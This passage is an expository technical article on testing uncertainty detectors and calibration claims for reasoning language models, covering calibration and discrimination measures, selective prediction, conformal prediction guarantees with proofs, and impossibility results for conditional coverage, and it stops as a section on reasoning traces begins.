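# Testing uncertainty detectors and calibration claims for reasoning language models

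## What a claim about a model's uncertainty says

Uncertainty estimation for language models means giving each answer a number that shows how likely it is to be wrong. People need this number when they act on answers without checking every one. For example, a hospital or a bank might accept the confident answers and send the doubtful ones to a member of staff. The idea is older than language models. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) wrote in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that the "reject option", which lets a classifier return no answer, was 60 years old.

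A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 are well-known examples from 2025. The steps written in one attempt at a question are called a trace. Given the question "What is 17 × 24?", a reasoning model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, add the two and answer 408. The trace is everything before the 408. Real traces are much longer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per attempt. Because the model usually picks its tokens partly at random, a second attempt at the same question can produce a different trace and a different answer.

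While it writes, the model computes a probability for every next token. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that none of these is the probability that the finished answer is right. A detector is any procedure that gives an answer or a trace a score meant to show how likely it is to be wrong. One detector is a prompt that asks the model how sure it is. Another runs the question several times and counts how often the answers agree. A third, called a probe, is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Most papers convert the score to a confidence, so that a higher value means the answer is more likely to be right.

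Testing a detector requires knowing which answers were right. Each answer gets a correctness label, right or wrong, from a grading rule that can itself be mistaken. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, labelled 347,496 traces from six reasoning models, using string matching for multiple-choice questions and another language model, GPT-5-nano, for open-ended ones. The choice of rule can change the results considerably. Alves and Vermeersch graded most of their answers against several acceptable reference answers per question and found 81% right. With a single reference per question, and the same answers and scores, the figure fell to 74% and one measure of their probe's miscalibration fell by about half.

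### Ten answers, seven of them right

A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with frequencies: of the answers given 80%, 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Discrimination is a different property, the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values.

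Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. A constant detector gives every answer a confidence of 70%. It is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers, because 70% of them are right, but it is useless for deciding which three to check. An overconfident detector gives the seven right answers 99% and the three wrong ones 98%. It ranks the answers perfectly, so a threshold between 98% and 99% would catch every error. But anyone who read its numbers as probabilities would expect fewer than one error in fifty answers, when the actual rate is three in ten.

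The usual measures quantify this. For n answers, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Perfect calibration is a statement about every possible value of p, and no finite sample can settle it, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute

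ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, accₘ the share of them that are right and confₘ their mean confidence. A common choice is ten bins of equal width. All ten answers from the constant detector fall in one bin, with a gap of zero. The overconfident detector's answers also share a bin, the one above 90%, with mean confidence 0.987 and accuracy 0.7, so its ECE is 0.287. If each distinct score had a bin of its own, the figure would be 0.301. The grouping is thus part of the measurement, quite apart from the sampling error that a small test brings.

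The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and log loss punishes confident mistakes harder:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Under log loss, a wrong answer given a probability of 70% scores 1.20, one given 98% scores 3.91, and one given 100% scores infinity. Lower is better on both scores. Both are also strictly proper, meaning that their expected value is lowest only when the stated probability is the true one, so a detector gains nothing on average by overstating or understating its probabilities.

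AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + ½ · tied pairs) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The constant detector gives both answers in every pair the same score, so it gets 0.5, which is chance. The overconfident detector gives the right answer the higher score in every pair, so it gets 1. The name "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve" comes from another way to compute the same number, which *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes. This method plots the share of right answers above each possible threshold against the share of wrong answers above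 it, and measures the area under the resulting curve.

| Measure | Constant detector | Overconfident detector | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0 | 0.287 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.611 | 1.181 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score and log loss both favour the detector that cannot find a single error. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains why. It splits the Brier score into three terms:

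Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups, so lower is better. Resolution is subtracted from the score and rewards separating groups whose accuracy differs from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the fraction of answers that are right, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The constant detector scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. With each distinct score as its own group, the overconfident detector scores 0.288 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.288. It has the maximum possible resolution, but the reliability penalty from its inflated confidence is larger.

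The overconfident detector's fault is less serious because it is easy to repair. Relabelling 99% as 100% and 98% as 0% keeps the order of the scores and makes the detector perfect on these ten answers. No relabelling helps the constant detector, because every answer would still get the same score. In practice, the correction has to be learned from other labelled answers, and how well it works on new ones has to be tested.

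Alves and Vermeersch found something close to this pair in 10,705 answers from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that is not a reasoning model. Their probe had an ECE of 0.22, which looks poor, but an AUROC of 0.88. A constant score set at the overall accuracy had an ECE of 0.00 and the same Brier score as the probe, 0.16. The model's stated confidence had a fairly good ECE of 0.07, but its AUROC was 0.57, barely above chance. Platt scaling, which uses labelled answers to fit an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, reduced the probe's ECE to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09 but left its AUROC unchanged. Alves and Vermeersch work for a consulting company and have not released their code. Results from one 2-billion-parameter model are also limited evidence for ranking methods, though the contrast between the measures does not depend on that ranking.

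The figures are worse for reasoning models. In the benchmark by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, the best AUROC was 0.672, which means that when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong one scored higher about a third of the time. A different method had the best ECE, 0.148. These results give only modest support to the persistent trade-off that Khanmohammadi and colleagues see between discrimination and calibration, since the method with the best ECE had an AUROC of 0.670, only 0.002 below the highest. They do show that which detector is best depends on the measure.

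Del and colleagues used only AUROC because of the kinds of scores they studied. A model's stated confidence is often on a distorted scale, and agreement among repeated attempts comes in coarse steps. With two attempts, for example, the majority answer's share can only be one half or one. Calibration measures are meant for scores that are probabilities, which these may not be. AUROC is a sound choice for comparing rankings, but it leaves open how a user should interpret a score of, say, 0.8.

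An AUROC also depends on which score is used, when it is taken, and which label it is checked against. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares a model's confidence before it solves a problem with its confidence afterwards. In mathematics, the AUROC for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.500 before and 0.791 after, so the first score was no better than chance as a detector and the second was fairly good. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests models that judge whether a text contains a fabrication, and uses AUROC for two purposes. One value measures how well the judge's probabilities rank fabricated texts above sound ones. The other measures whether the judge's confidence is higher when its verdict is correct, and a judge could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

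Correlation is a looser measure than any of these. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other models tested. A high correlation does not show that a model is calibrated, because subtracting 20 points from every stated confidence would leave the correlation unchanged.

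All these statistics describe collections of answers. A single question normally has one label, right or wrong, and we cannot tell from one label whether the proper confidence was 60% or 90%. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that comparing confidence with frequency tests agreement within groups, so a detector can pass even when its probability for each individual question is wrong. The constant detector passes this way. Log loss does respond to errors on individual questions, but it also includes the uncertainty that no detector could remove, and on ordinary data nobody knows how large that part is.

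### Accepted answers, and two words with double meanings

Many users never look at the probabilities. They set a threshold τ, accept every answer whose confidence reaches it and review the rest. Two numbers describe the result:

Acceptance rate = (number of answers with pᵢ ≥ τ) / n

Accuracy among accepted answers = (number of right answers with pᵢ ≥ τ) / (number of answers with pᵢ ≥ τ)

At a threshold of 98.5%, the overconfident detector accepts seven of the ten answers, and all seven are right. At a threshold of 90%, it accepts all ten, and 70% of them are right. The constant detector can only accept all ten or none. Geifman and El-Yaniv plot the error rate among accepted answers, which they call selective risk, against the acceptance rate, because either number alone is easy to improve by making the other worse.

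A claim about an error rate should also state the denominator. If a detector accepts five answers out of ten and one of the five is wrong, the error rate is 20% among accepted answers and 10% among all answers. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) bounds the share of all queries that are both accepted and wrong. A 10% limit on this share allows a 20% error rate among accepted answers when the detector accepts half. A reader who thinks the limit applies to accepted answers will believe the system is safer than it is.

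"Coverage" is more confusing because it has two meanings. Papers on selective prediction, such as those by Geifman and El-Yaniv and by Alves and Vermeersch, use it to mean the acceptance rate. In conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of candidate answers instead of a single one, coverage is the share of questions whose prediction set contains the right answer. If the sets for nine questions out of ten contain the right answer, coverage is 90%, even if some of those sets list three options. A method with no skill can reach 100% coverage of either kind, by accepting every answer or by putting every option in each set.

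A single paper can use "coverage" in both senses. In his abstract, Basu reports "94.0% guaranteed coverage" on a dataset of requests to voice assistants. This is an acceptance rate, the share of requests that the system handles by itself while the error bound holds. A reader used to conformal prediction would take it to mean how often a prediction set contains the truth, and Basu also uses the word in that sense when he compares his method with conformal sets. The two quantities are also related. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that sets with 90% coverage over all cases may have much less on a selected group of cases, and the answers that a detector lets through are such a group. From here on, "coverage" refers only to prediction sets.

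"Calibration set" is also misleading, because a method's use of one is no evidence that its scores are calibrated. The term means labelled examples, kept apart from training and test data, that are used to set a threshold or rescale a score. Guo and colleagues used held-out examples for temperature scaling, which fits a single number that softens or sharpens a network's confidence and outputs corrected probabilities. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) uses a "conformal calibration set" to choose a cutoff that makes the prediction sets large enough, a step that produces no probabilities. Someone could likewise use a calibration set to place the overconfident detector's threshold at 98.5%, and its scores would still be 98% and 99%.

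### Guarantee, measurement and prediction

The claim "95% of the answers this detector accepts are right" could be a consequence of a theorem, a count from past data, or an expectation about answers nobody has seen yet. Papers and product pages switch between these meanings, although different evidence is relevant to each.

A formal guarantee is a theorem that bounds an error rate whenever its stated assumptions hold. Geifman and El-Yaniv proved one for accepted answers. Given labelled examples drawn independently from some fixed distribution, their procedure picks a threshold, and the chance that the error rate among accepted cases exceeds a limit set in advance is below a chosen δ. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee at most 2% error with probability 99.9% while accepting almost 60% of the images. (An image counted as an error only if the true label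 was missing from the network's five best guesses.) For conformal prediction the bound is on coverage:

P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the user tolerates. The assumption here is exchangeability, meaning that one could reorder the calibration and test examples without changing their joint distribution.

Bad results in use are evidence that a theorem's assumptions did not hold, since only a flaw in the proof counts against the theorem itself. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of five classifiers for chronic kidney disease, gives an example. The target was for 90% of the prediction sets to contain the true label. Four of the five classifiers met it on test patients from the original dataset, with coverage as high as 98.4%. On patients from a different hospital database, coverage fell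 to between 20.6% and 24.7%, so the sets missed the true label about three times in four. The study correctly attributes the drop to the change of population and not to the conformal method, but the sets were still unreliable for anyone who used them on those patients.

Even where the assumptions hold, the bound guarantees less than people tend to think. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the bound applies to average coverage over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a user's particular set may be somewhat higher or lower. The bound also doesn't apply to individual cases. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, cite applied papers that present conformal sets as "personalized" uncertainty, and compare this mistake to the common misreading of a 95% confidence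 interval.

A measurement is a statement about data that already exist. Alves and Vermeersch set their probe's threshold at 0.5 and found that 95% of the accepted answers in their validation data were right. A detector whose reliability rests on such measurements, with no theorem that bounds its errors, is a heuristic detector, and they say that they offer no bound. Only a fault in how someone made it counts against a measurement, such as wrong labels, test questions that leaked into training, or a threshold tuned on the same answers used to score it. The last fault occurs in the same paper, where they chose a threshold so that one of their simpler detectors, which reads only the text of the question and answer, would reach 97% accuracy. On answers held back from that choice, it reached 94.2%, nearly double the intended error rate. Results on new data don't refute a sound measurement, because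 it describes only the data it was made on.

If someone reads "95% of accepted answers are right" as advice to install the probe elsewhere, the claim becomes a prediction about new questions, and results on those questions can contradict it. Alves and Vermeersch tested this on six question-answering datasets that the probe had not seen in training. At the same threshold, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. The ranking held up better, with AUROC falling from 0.88 to 0.83. They then used the new answers to choose, with hindsight, a threshold that would bring accuracy back to 95%. At that threshold, the probe accepted only 20.7% of the answers, compared with 62.1% on the original data. Part of the drop occurred because the model got 65% of the new questions right, down from 81% on the original data, so there were more errors to let through. Alves and Vermeersch could not separate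 this effect from changes in the probe's scores.

To make a prediction from a theorem or a measurement, one must also assume that the new questions will resemble the old ones in the respects that matter. This premise is explicit in a formal guarantee, since it is the theorem's own assumption applied to a particular place and time, but it usually goes unstated for a heuristic detector. Basu notes that the common practice of trying many thresholds on a validation set and keeping a good one gives no statistical guarantee on the error rate in deployment. A prediction made this way may still be true. Testing it requires knowing which questions, model and threshold the claim covers, and how large a shortfall would count as a falsifier, a result that would oblige the claimant to give up the claim.

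## Mathematical proof: coverage guarantees and their limits

Split conformal prediction is the standard way to get prediction sets with guaranteed coverage. It splits the labelled data into two parts, one for training the model or its score and the other to serve as the calibration set. The proof requires no assumptions about the model, so it applies to a reasoning model as well as to a linear regression.

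Suppose the questions are multiple-choice with four options. A score s(x, y) measures how badly option y fits question x, judging by the model's output. One simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the option, so an option with probability 0.7 scores 0.3. For a reasoning model, the share of repeated attempts that end in the option could replace the probability. If the user tolerates an error rate of α, the procedure is:

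1. Fix the score s before looking at the calibration set.
2. Compute the score of the right answer to each of the n calibration questions.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, return every option whose score is at most q.

With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 15%. If the options have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two.

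The right answer to the new question also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. The set contains the right answer exactly when this score is at most q. If we sort the new score together with the 19 calibration scores from smallest to largest, exchangeability makes it equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions. If it is in position 18 or lower, at most 17 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed q, the 18th smallest of them. If it is in position 19 or 20, it exceeds q and the set misses the right answer. The probability that the set contains the right answer is therefore 18/20, or 90%.

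For any n, the same count gives

P(right answer is in the set) ≥ k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The first relation is an equality if no two scores are the same. Ties can only raise coverage. This matters when scores are based on agreement among a few attempts, because many answers then share a score.

The n + 1 in the formula accounts for the new question. With 20 calibration questions, the plain 90th percentile would be the 18th smallest score, and coverage would be 18/21, or 85.7%. The formula rounds 0.9 × 21 = 18.9 up to 19, which gives 19/21, or 90.5%. With eight calibration questions, k is 9 and there is no ninth score, so by convention the threshold is infinity and the set contains every option. A 90% target needs at least nine calibration questions before the sets can exclude anything, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

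The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is bad. If the model's probabilities are noise, right answers often get high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, calls the choice of score the most important decision in practice, because a poor score produces sets too large to be useful.

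Exchangeability is easier to lose. Vellore and Jha (2026) warn in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* that dropping the calibration questions the model got wrong, on the view that they are noise, breaks the guarantee. The remaining right answers have unusually low scores, so the threshold is too low and the sets are too small. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) show in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* that exchangeability can also break when someone changes the model's numerical precision or its temperature, which controls how random its choice of tokens is.

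### The coverage of one particular calibration set

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, but in practice a user draws one set and keeps its threshold. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that coverage is then fixed at a value the user doesn't know.

The distribution of this number has a simple form if the questions are independent draws from one population and the scores have no ties. Replace each calibration score by its percentile among the right-answer scores of the whole population. The percentiles of random draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage of a threshold is its own percentile, because that is the share of right answers that score no higher. Coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n evenly spread random numbers, which follows a known law:

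coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with mean k / (n + 1).

With 19 calibration questions, coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. Coverage is below 80% if at least 18 of the 19 percentiles fall below 0.8, which has probability 19 × 0.8¹⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁹ = 0.083. So about one calibration set in twelve gives less than 80% coverage, and 42% of them give less than the 90% target. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the general point that the guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage.

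More calibration questions narrow the spread, as these values for a 90% target show:

| Calibration questions | Score used as threshold | Coverage for the middle 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th smallest | 74.0% to 98.7% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 83.6% to 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 88.1% to 91.8% |
| 10,000 | 9,001st smallest | 89.4% to 90.6% |

With 1,000 calibration questions, coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution. Its standard deviation is slightly under one percentage point, which is small enough for most uses. A user who wants only a 5% chance that coverage with their particular calibration set falls below 90% can use the 916th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 901st. This makes the prediction sets a little larger and raises average coverage to 91.5%.

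Exchangeability alone is not enough for the Beta law. For example, a fixed set of 20 questions can be split at random into 19 for calibration and one for testing. The random order makes the questions exchangeable, and average coverage is 90%. But the 19 calibration questions determine which question is left, so coverage given the calibration set is either 0% or 100%.

Measuring coverage on test questions adds another source of chance. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that measured coverage follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which combines random variation from the calibration set and the test set. With 1,000 calibration and 500 test questions, a result of 88% or less occurs about one time in eight even if every assumption holds. A larger test set would bring the result closer to the true coverage for that one calibration set, which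 may differ from the 90% target.

### Bounds on errors other than missed answers

Many detectors accept or reject a single answer rather than return a set of answers, and their users want a limit on the wrong answers the detector accepts. Conformal risk control extends the rank argument to this case.

Suppose a detector gives each answer an error score and accepts the answer if the score is at most λ. A loss of 1 means that the detector accepted a wrong answer, and every other outcome has a loss of 0. Raising λ can turn a 0 into a 1, but never a 1 into a 0, because an accepted answer stays accepted at every higher threshold. For losses that move in only one direction like this, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, state the rule as follows. Choose the largest λ that satisfies

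(1 + number of calibration questions with loss 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and accept nothing if no threshold does. The expected loss on a new question is then at most α.

With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the rule permits one accepted error among them. The proof uses the order in which the 20 questions, including the new one, become accepted errors as λ rises from its lowest value. At the chosen threshold, at most one calibration question has become an accepted error. If the new question is also an accepted error, it must be among the first two of the 20 to become one. By exchangeability, the probability of that is at most 2/20.

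This bounds the share of all questions on which the detector accepts a wrong answer, which is the quantity in Basu's guarantee. It does not bound the error rate among accepted answers, which can go up or down as the threshold rises. For example, if a strict threshold admits only one answer, a wrong one, the error rate is 100%, and loosening the threshold to admit a right answer as well lowers it to 50%. This error rate therefore does not meet the condition on the loss.

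Learn-then-test works without this condition, provided that the calibration questions are drawn independently from the population where the detector will be used. The user lists candidate thresholds in advance and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that the error rate among accepted answers is above α. If the detector accepts m calibration answers and e of them are wrong, the p-value is the probability of e or fewer errors in m answers when the true rate is exactly α. A small p-value supports calling the threshold safe. For example, 29 accepted answers without an error are enough to support a limit of 10%, because at a true error rate of 10% the probability of no errors in 29 answers is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%.

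That calculation is for one threshold. Testing ten gives ten chances of a false pass, so each test has to be stricter. Dividing the permitted 5% by ten leaves 0.5% for each threshold, and an error-free run then needs 51 answers. Another option is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%. The usual practice that Basu criticises includes no such correction.

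Learn-then-test bounds the error rate at the chosen threshold with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, where δ is the 5% in the example. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee for accepted answers has the same form. Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets, so an individual user's error rate may exceed α. Learn-then-test's guarantee is more relevant to someone who calibrates once and then relies on the result for months, but the method typically accepts fewer answers.

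Users who need probabilities want a bound on miscalibration instead, and histogram binning provides one. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) describes the method, which sorts the calibration answers by score and divides them into bins of nearly equal size. It then replaces every score in a bin with the share of that bin's answers that are right. If a bin holds 100 answers with scores between 0.81 and 0.87, and 74 of them are right, any new answer with a score in this range gets a probability of 74%.

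The proof for one bin uses the same argument as an opinion poll, that the share in a large random sample is probably close to the share in the population. If the boundaries of ten bins are fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, shows that 265 answers per bin are enough for all ten stated probabilities to be within ten percentage points of the true ones, with probability at least 90%.

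In the original method, the same calibration answers determine both the boundaries and the shares, which complicates the proof. Using separate answers for each task solves this but requires more data. Gupta and Ramdas calculate that an earlier bound for the split version requires about 17,500 answers for ten bins, a gap of at most ten points and a failure probability of 10%. They call the figure conservative, and in their experiment far fewer were enough. They also prove guarantees for the original method. Given a bin's boundaries, the scores inside it behave like fresh independent draws from that range, so using the data twice does no harm. On a credit-default dataset with 1,000 calibration points, the stated probability was within five points of the observed frequency for about 79% of cases when they used the data twice and 63% when they split it.

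The meaning of "within ε" differs between marginal and conditional calibration. In an example from Gupta and Ramdas, a predictor states 20% in nine cases out of ten, where the true frequency is 30%, and 80% in the rest, where the true frequency is 60%. Marginal calibration only requires the gap between stated probability and true frequency to be within ε in a given share of cases, so this predictor satisfies it for 90% of cases with an ε of 10 points. Conditional calibration requires every stated probability to be within ε of the true frequency, so the same predictor satisfies it only if ε is at least 20 points. When conditional calibration holds, ECE is also at most ε.

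None of these bounds concerns discrimination. Histogram binning with a single bin gives every answer the same probability, like the constant detector, yet it has the tightest calibration guarantee because it uses all the data for one estimate. More bins make the probabilities more informative, but each one is estimated from fewer answers.

### What 90% coverage leaves open

Coverage is an average over questions. If the sets contain the right answer for 95% of the easy questions, which make up 80% of the total, and for 70% of the hard ones, overall coverage is

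0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90.

The guarantee holds even though someone who mostly asks hard questions gets three times the error rate they expected. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which a doctor's predictions could have 95% coverage over all patients but 0% for patients under 25, as long as higher coverage for older patients makes up the difference.

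If the groups are known in advance, the fix is to run split conformal prediction separately in each one, with a threshold set from that group's calibration questions. The same proof then gives 90% coverage in every group. But each group needs enough calibration questions. If only 20 of 100 are hard, the threshold for hard questions depends on those 20 alone, and a group with fewer than nine gets prediction sets that include every option. We must also be able to tell which group a new question belongs to before we know its answer. We can do this for subject or length, but whether the model finds a question hard is close to what the detector is meant to estimate.

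A second limitation is that a procedure can reach the target coverage while ignoring the question. A set that lists every option always contains the correct answer, so returning that set with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise gives exactly 90% coverage. A claim of 90% coverage therefore means little unless the size of the sets is also reported.

Even small prediction sets can mislead when used as a detector. One natural rule is to accept an answer when its set has only one option. Out of 1,000 questions, 90% coverage permits 100 sets that omit the correct answer. If 300 of the sets have one option, all 100 misses could be among them, and a third of the accepted answers would be wrong. Bounding that error rate requires a method such as learn-then-test.

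Open-ended questions cause another problem. Step 4 of the procedure tries every possible answer, which is easy with four options but not when the answer can be any text. A practical system has to build its set from the answers the model produces in a limited number of attempts, and the right one may not be among them. If a model gives the right answer in 5% of its attempts, 20 independent attempts will all miss it 36% of the time, and changing the threshold cannot add it to the set.

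If the right answer to a calibration question never appears among the model's answers, conformal prediction can keep its guarantee by giving that answer an infinite score. In the example with 19 calibration questions, two such cases are enough to make the 18th smallest score infinite. The prediction set for every new question then includes every possible answer, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. If the analyst instead leaves these questions out of the calibration set, the prediction sets look informative, but the guarantee applies only to questions whose right answer the model produces, and nobody can check whether a new question is one of them. Doula and Mühlhäuser kept to tasks with fixed lists of labels partly because open-ended generation would confuse their comparison.

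### Why no method can guarantee coverage for each question

Ideally, a method would have 90% coverage for every individual question, whatever its difficulty, which statisticians call conditional coverage. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the population.

The proof relies on the fact that data cannot rule out an unexpected answer to a question outside the sample. It compares two populations that are identical except for the right answer to one question x, which makes up a tiny share p of all questions. In the second population, the right answer to x is y, which can be any option, however absurd. A sample of n labelled questions looks the same in both populations unless it includes x, which happens with probability at most np. A method that guarantees conditional coverage for every population must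 include y in its prediction set for x in the second population with probability at least 1 − α. Because the sample can distinguish the two populations with probability at most np, the method must also include y in the first with probability at least 1 − α − np.

Suppose x occurs once in a million questions, there are 1,000 labelled examples and α is 0.1. Then the set for x must contain option y with a probability of at least 89.9%. The same holds for the other options, so on average the set contains at least 3.6 of the four. That is no better than returning all four options nine times out of ten and none otherwise. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the proof for continuous inputs, which never repeat. The term np then disappears, and every possible answer must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α. The result applies to all such populations, even simple, well-behaved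 ones, because the method's guarantee must also hold for the others.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker aim was achievable: 1 − α coverage for every group that makes up at least a share g of the population, without naming the groups in advance. A crude method is to make the sets large enough that they miss the right answer in at most a share αg of all cases. Even if every miss falls in one group of size g, that group's error rate is at most αg / g = α. For 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, this means running split conformal prediction at 99.5%, which makes the sets very large.

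They proved that no method can do essentially better. For numerical answers, where the prediction set is an interval, the average width is at least

the minimum over c from 0 to 1 of [(1 − α) / (1 − cα)] · L(1 − cαg),

where L(p) is the smallest average width that would give coverage p to someone who knew the population exactly. At c = 1 this is the width of the crude solution. Smaller values of c describe versions that return an empty set now and then and wider intervals the rest of the time.

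The main step in the proof shows that a guarantee for groups of questions also holds for groups of question-answer pairs. The cases where the right answer is most unexpected, say the most extreme 10%, are not a group of questions, because membership depends on the answer. But we can draw a very long list of cases from the population, half of them from this extreme 10%, and treat the list as a new population, with weights that restore the original proportions. No question appears on the list twice, so each has only one answer. The extreme cases on the list are therefore a group of questions, and the guarantee applies to them. A small sample from the list looks just like one from the original population, so the method must perform equally well there too. It must cover 95% of the cases that are hardest to cover, which only wide intervals can do. For a detector, these cases include the questions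 on which the model is confidently wrong.

*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists proofs that inference about a conditional mean or median faces the same difficulty, along with methods designed for relaxed forms of conditional coverage.

The impossibility result does not apply to a limited collection of groups, even if the groups overlap. Barber and colleagues adapt split conformal prediction so that each new question gets the largest threshold among the sufficiently common groups it belongs to. How well this works depends on the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. The intervals can be nearly as short as possible if this dimension is small compared with the number of examples, but if it is too large, the crude solution is again about the best available.

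Groups can be defined by similarity, as all questions whose internal activations lie within some distance of a given point. Activations are often lists of thousands of numbers, and for lists of 4,096 numbers the VC dimension of these groups is 4,097. The version of the negative result for exchangeable data applies once the VC dimension reaches 2n + 2, which is 2,002 for 1,000 labelled examples. A guarantee for every such group would therefore be no better than the crude solution here, although a dozen subject categories would cause no difficulty.

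### Why smooth recalibration cannot have a general proof

Platt scaling and temperature scaling are more popular than histogram binning, partly because they keep fine distinctions between scores. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that neither can have the kind of guarantee that binning has. Calibration error can be guaranteed to shrink to zero for every population as data accumulate only if the detector's output takes at most countably many values, and Platt scaling and temperature scaling produce a continuous range.

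The proof links calibration to confidence intervals and then to prediction sets. Suppose a method guarantees that its stated probability is within ε of the true frequency, except in a share α of cases. Then the stated probability plus or minus ε is a confidence interval for the true frequency among answers with that score.

Next, consider two populations in which no two sampled answers share a score. In the first, every answer has a 50% chance of being right, whatever its score. In the second, a coin toss decided in advance, for each possible score, whether answers with that score are always right or always wrong. Nobody can distinguish the two populations from a finite sample, because each score appears once with one label. In the second population, the true frequency at each score is 0 or 1, the same as the label, so the interval has to contain the label. Since the samples look alike, the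 interval must contain the label in the first population as well.

But in the first population, the label of a new answer is a fresh coin toss. An interval that contains only one of the values 0 and 1 misses the label half the time. To miss at most a share α of labels, intervals must contain both values in at least a share 1 − 2α of cases. An interval from 0 to 1 has an ε of at least 0.5, so if α is below 0.5, no amount of calibration data can bring ε below 0.5. A stated probability of 50% with a margin of 50 points gives the user no information.

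Binning gives many calibration answers the same output value, so the data can be used to estimate how often answers with that value are right. Rounding a computer's decimals also makes the number of possible values finite, but it does not help much because there are still far more possible values than labelled answers, and almost every score appears only once.

The theorem is compatible with Platt scaling working well, as it did on Alves and Vermeersch's probe. In most real populations, answers with scores of 0.812 and 0.813 probably have similar chances of being right, and a smooth curve can make use of this. But the similarity is an assumption about the population, so anyone relying on Platt scaling has to check the result on labelled answers from the setting where they will use it.

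## Guarantees for whole reasoning traces

The proofs in the previous section treat each question as one unit with one score and one label. A trace has many steps, and each may depend on earlier ones. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 350 and 17 × 4 is 68, then adds the two and answers 418. The addition is correct, but its result is wrong because the first product should be 340. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether to label the addition "right", since that is a matter of convention.

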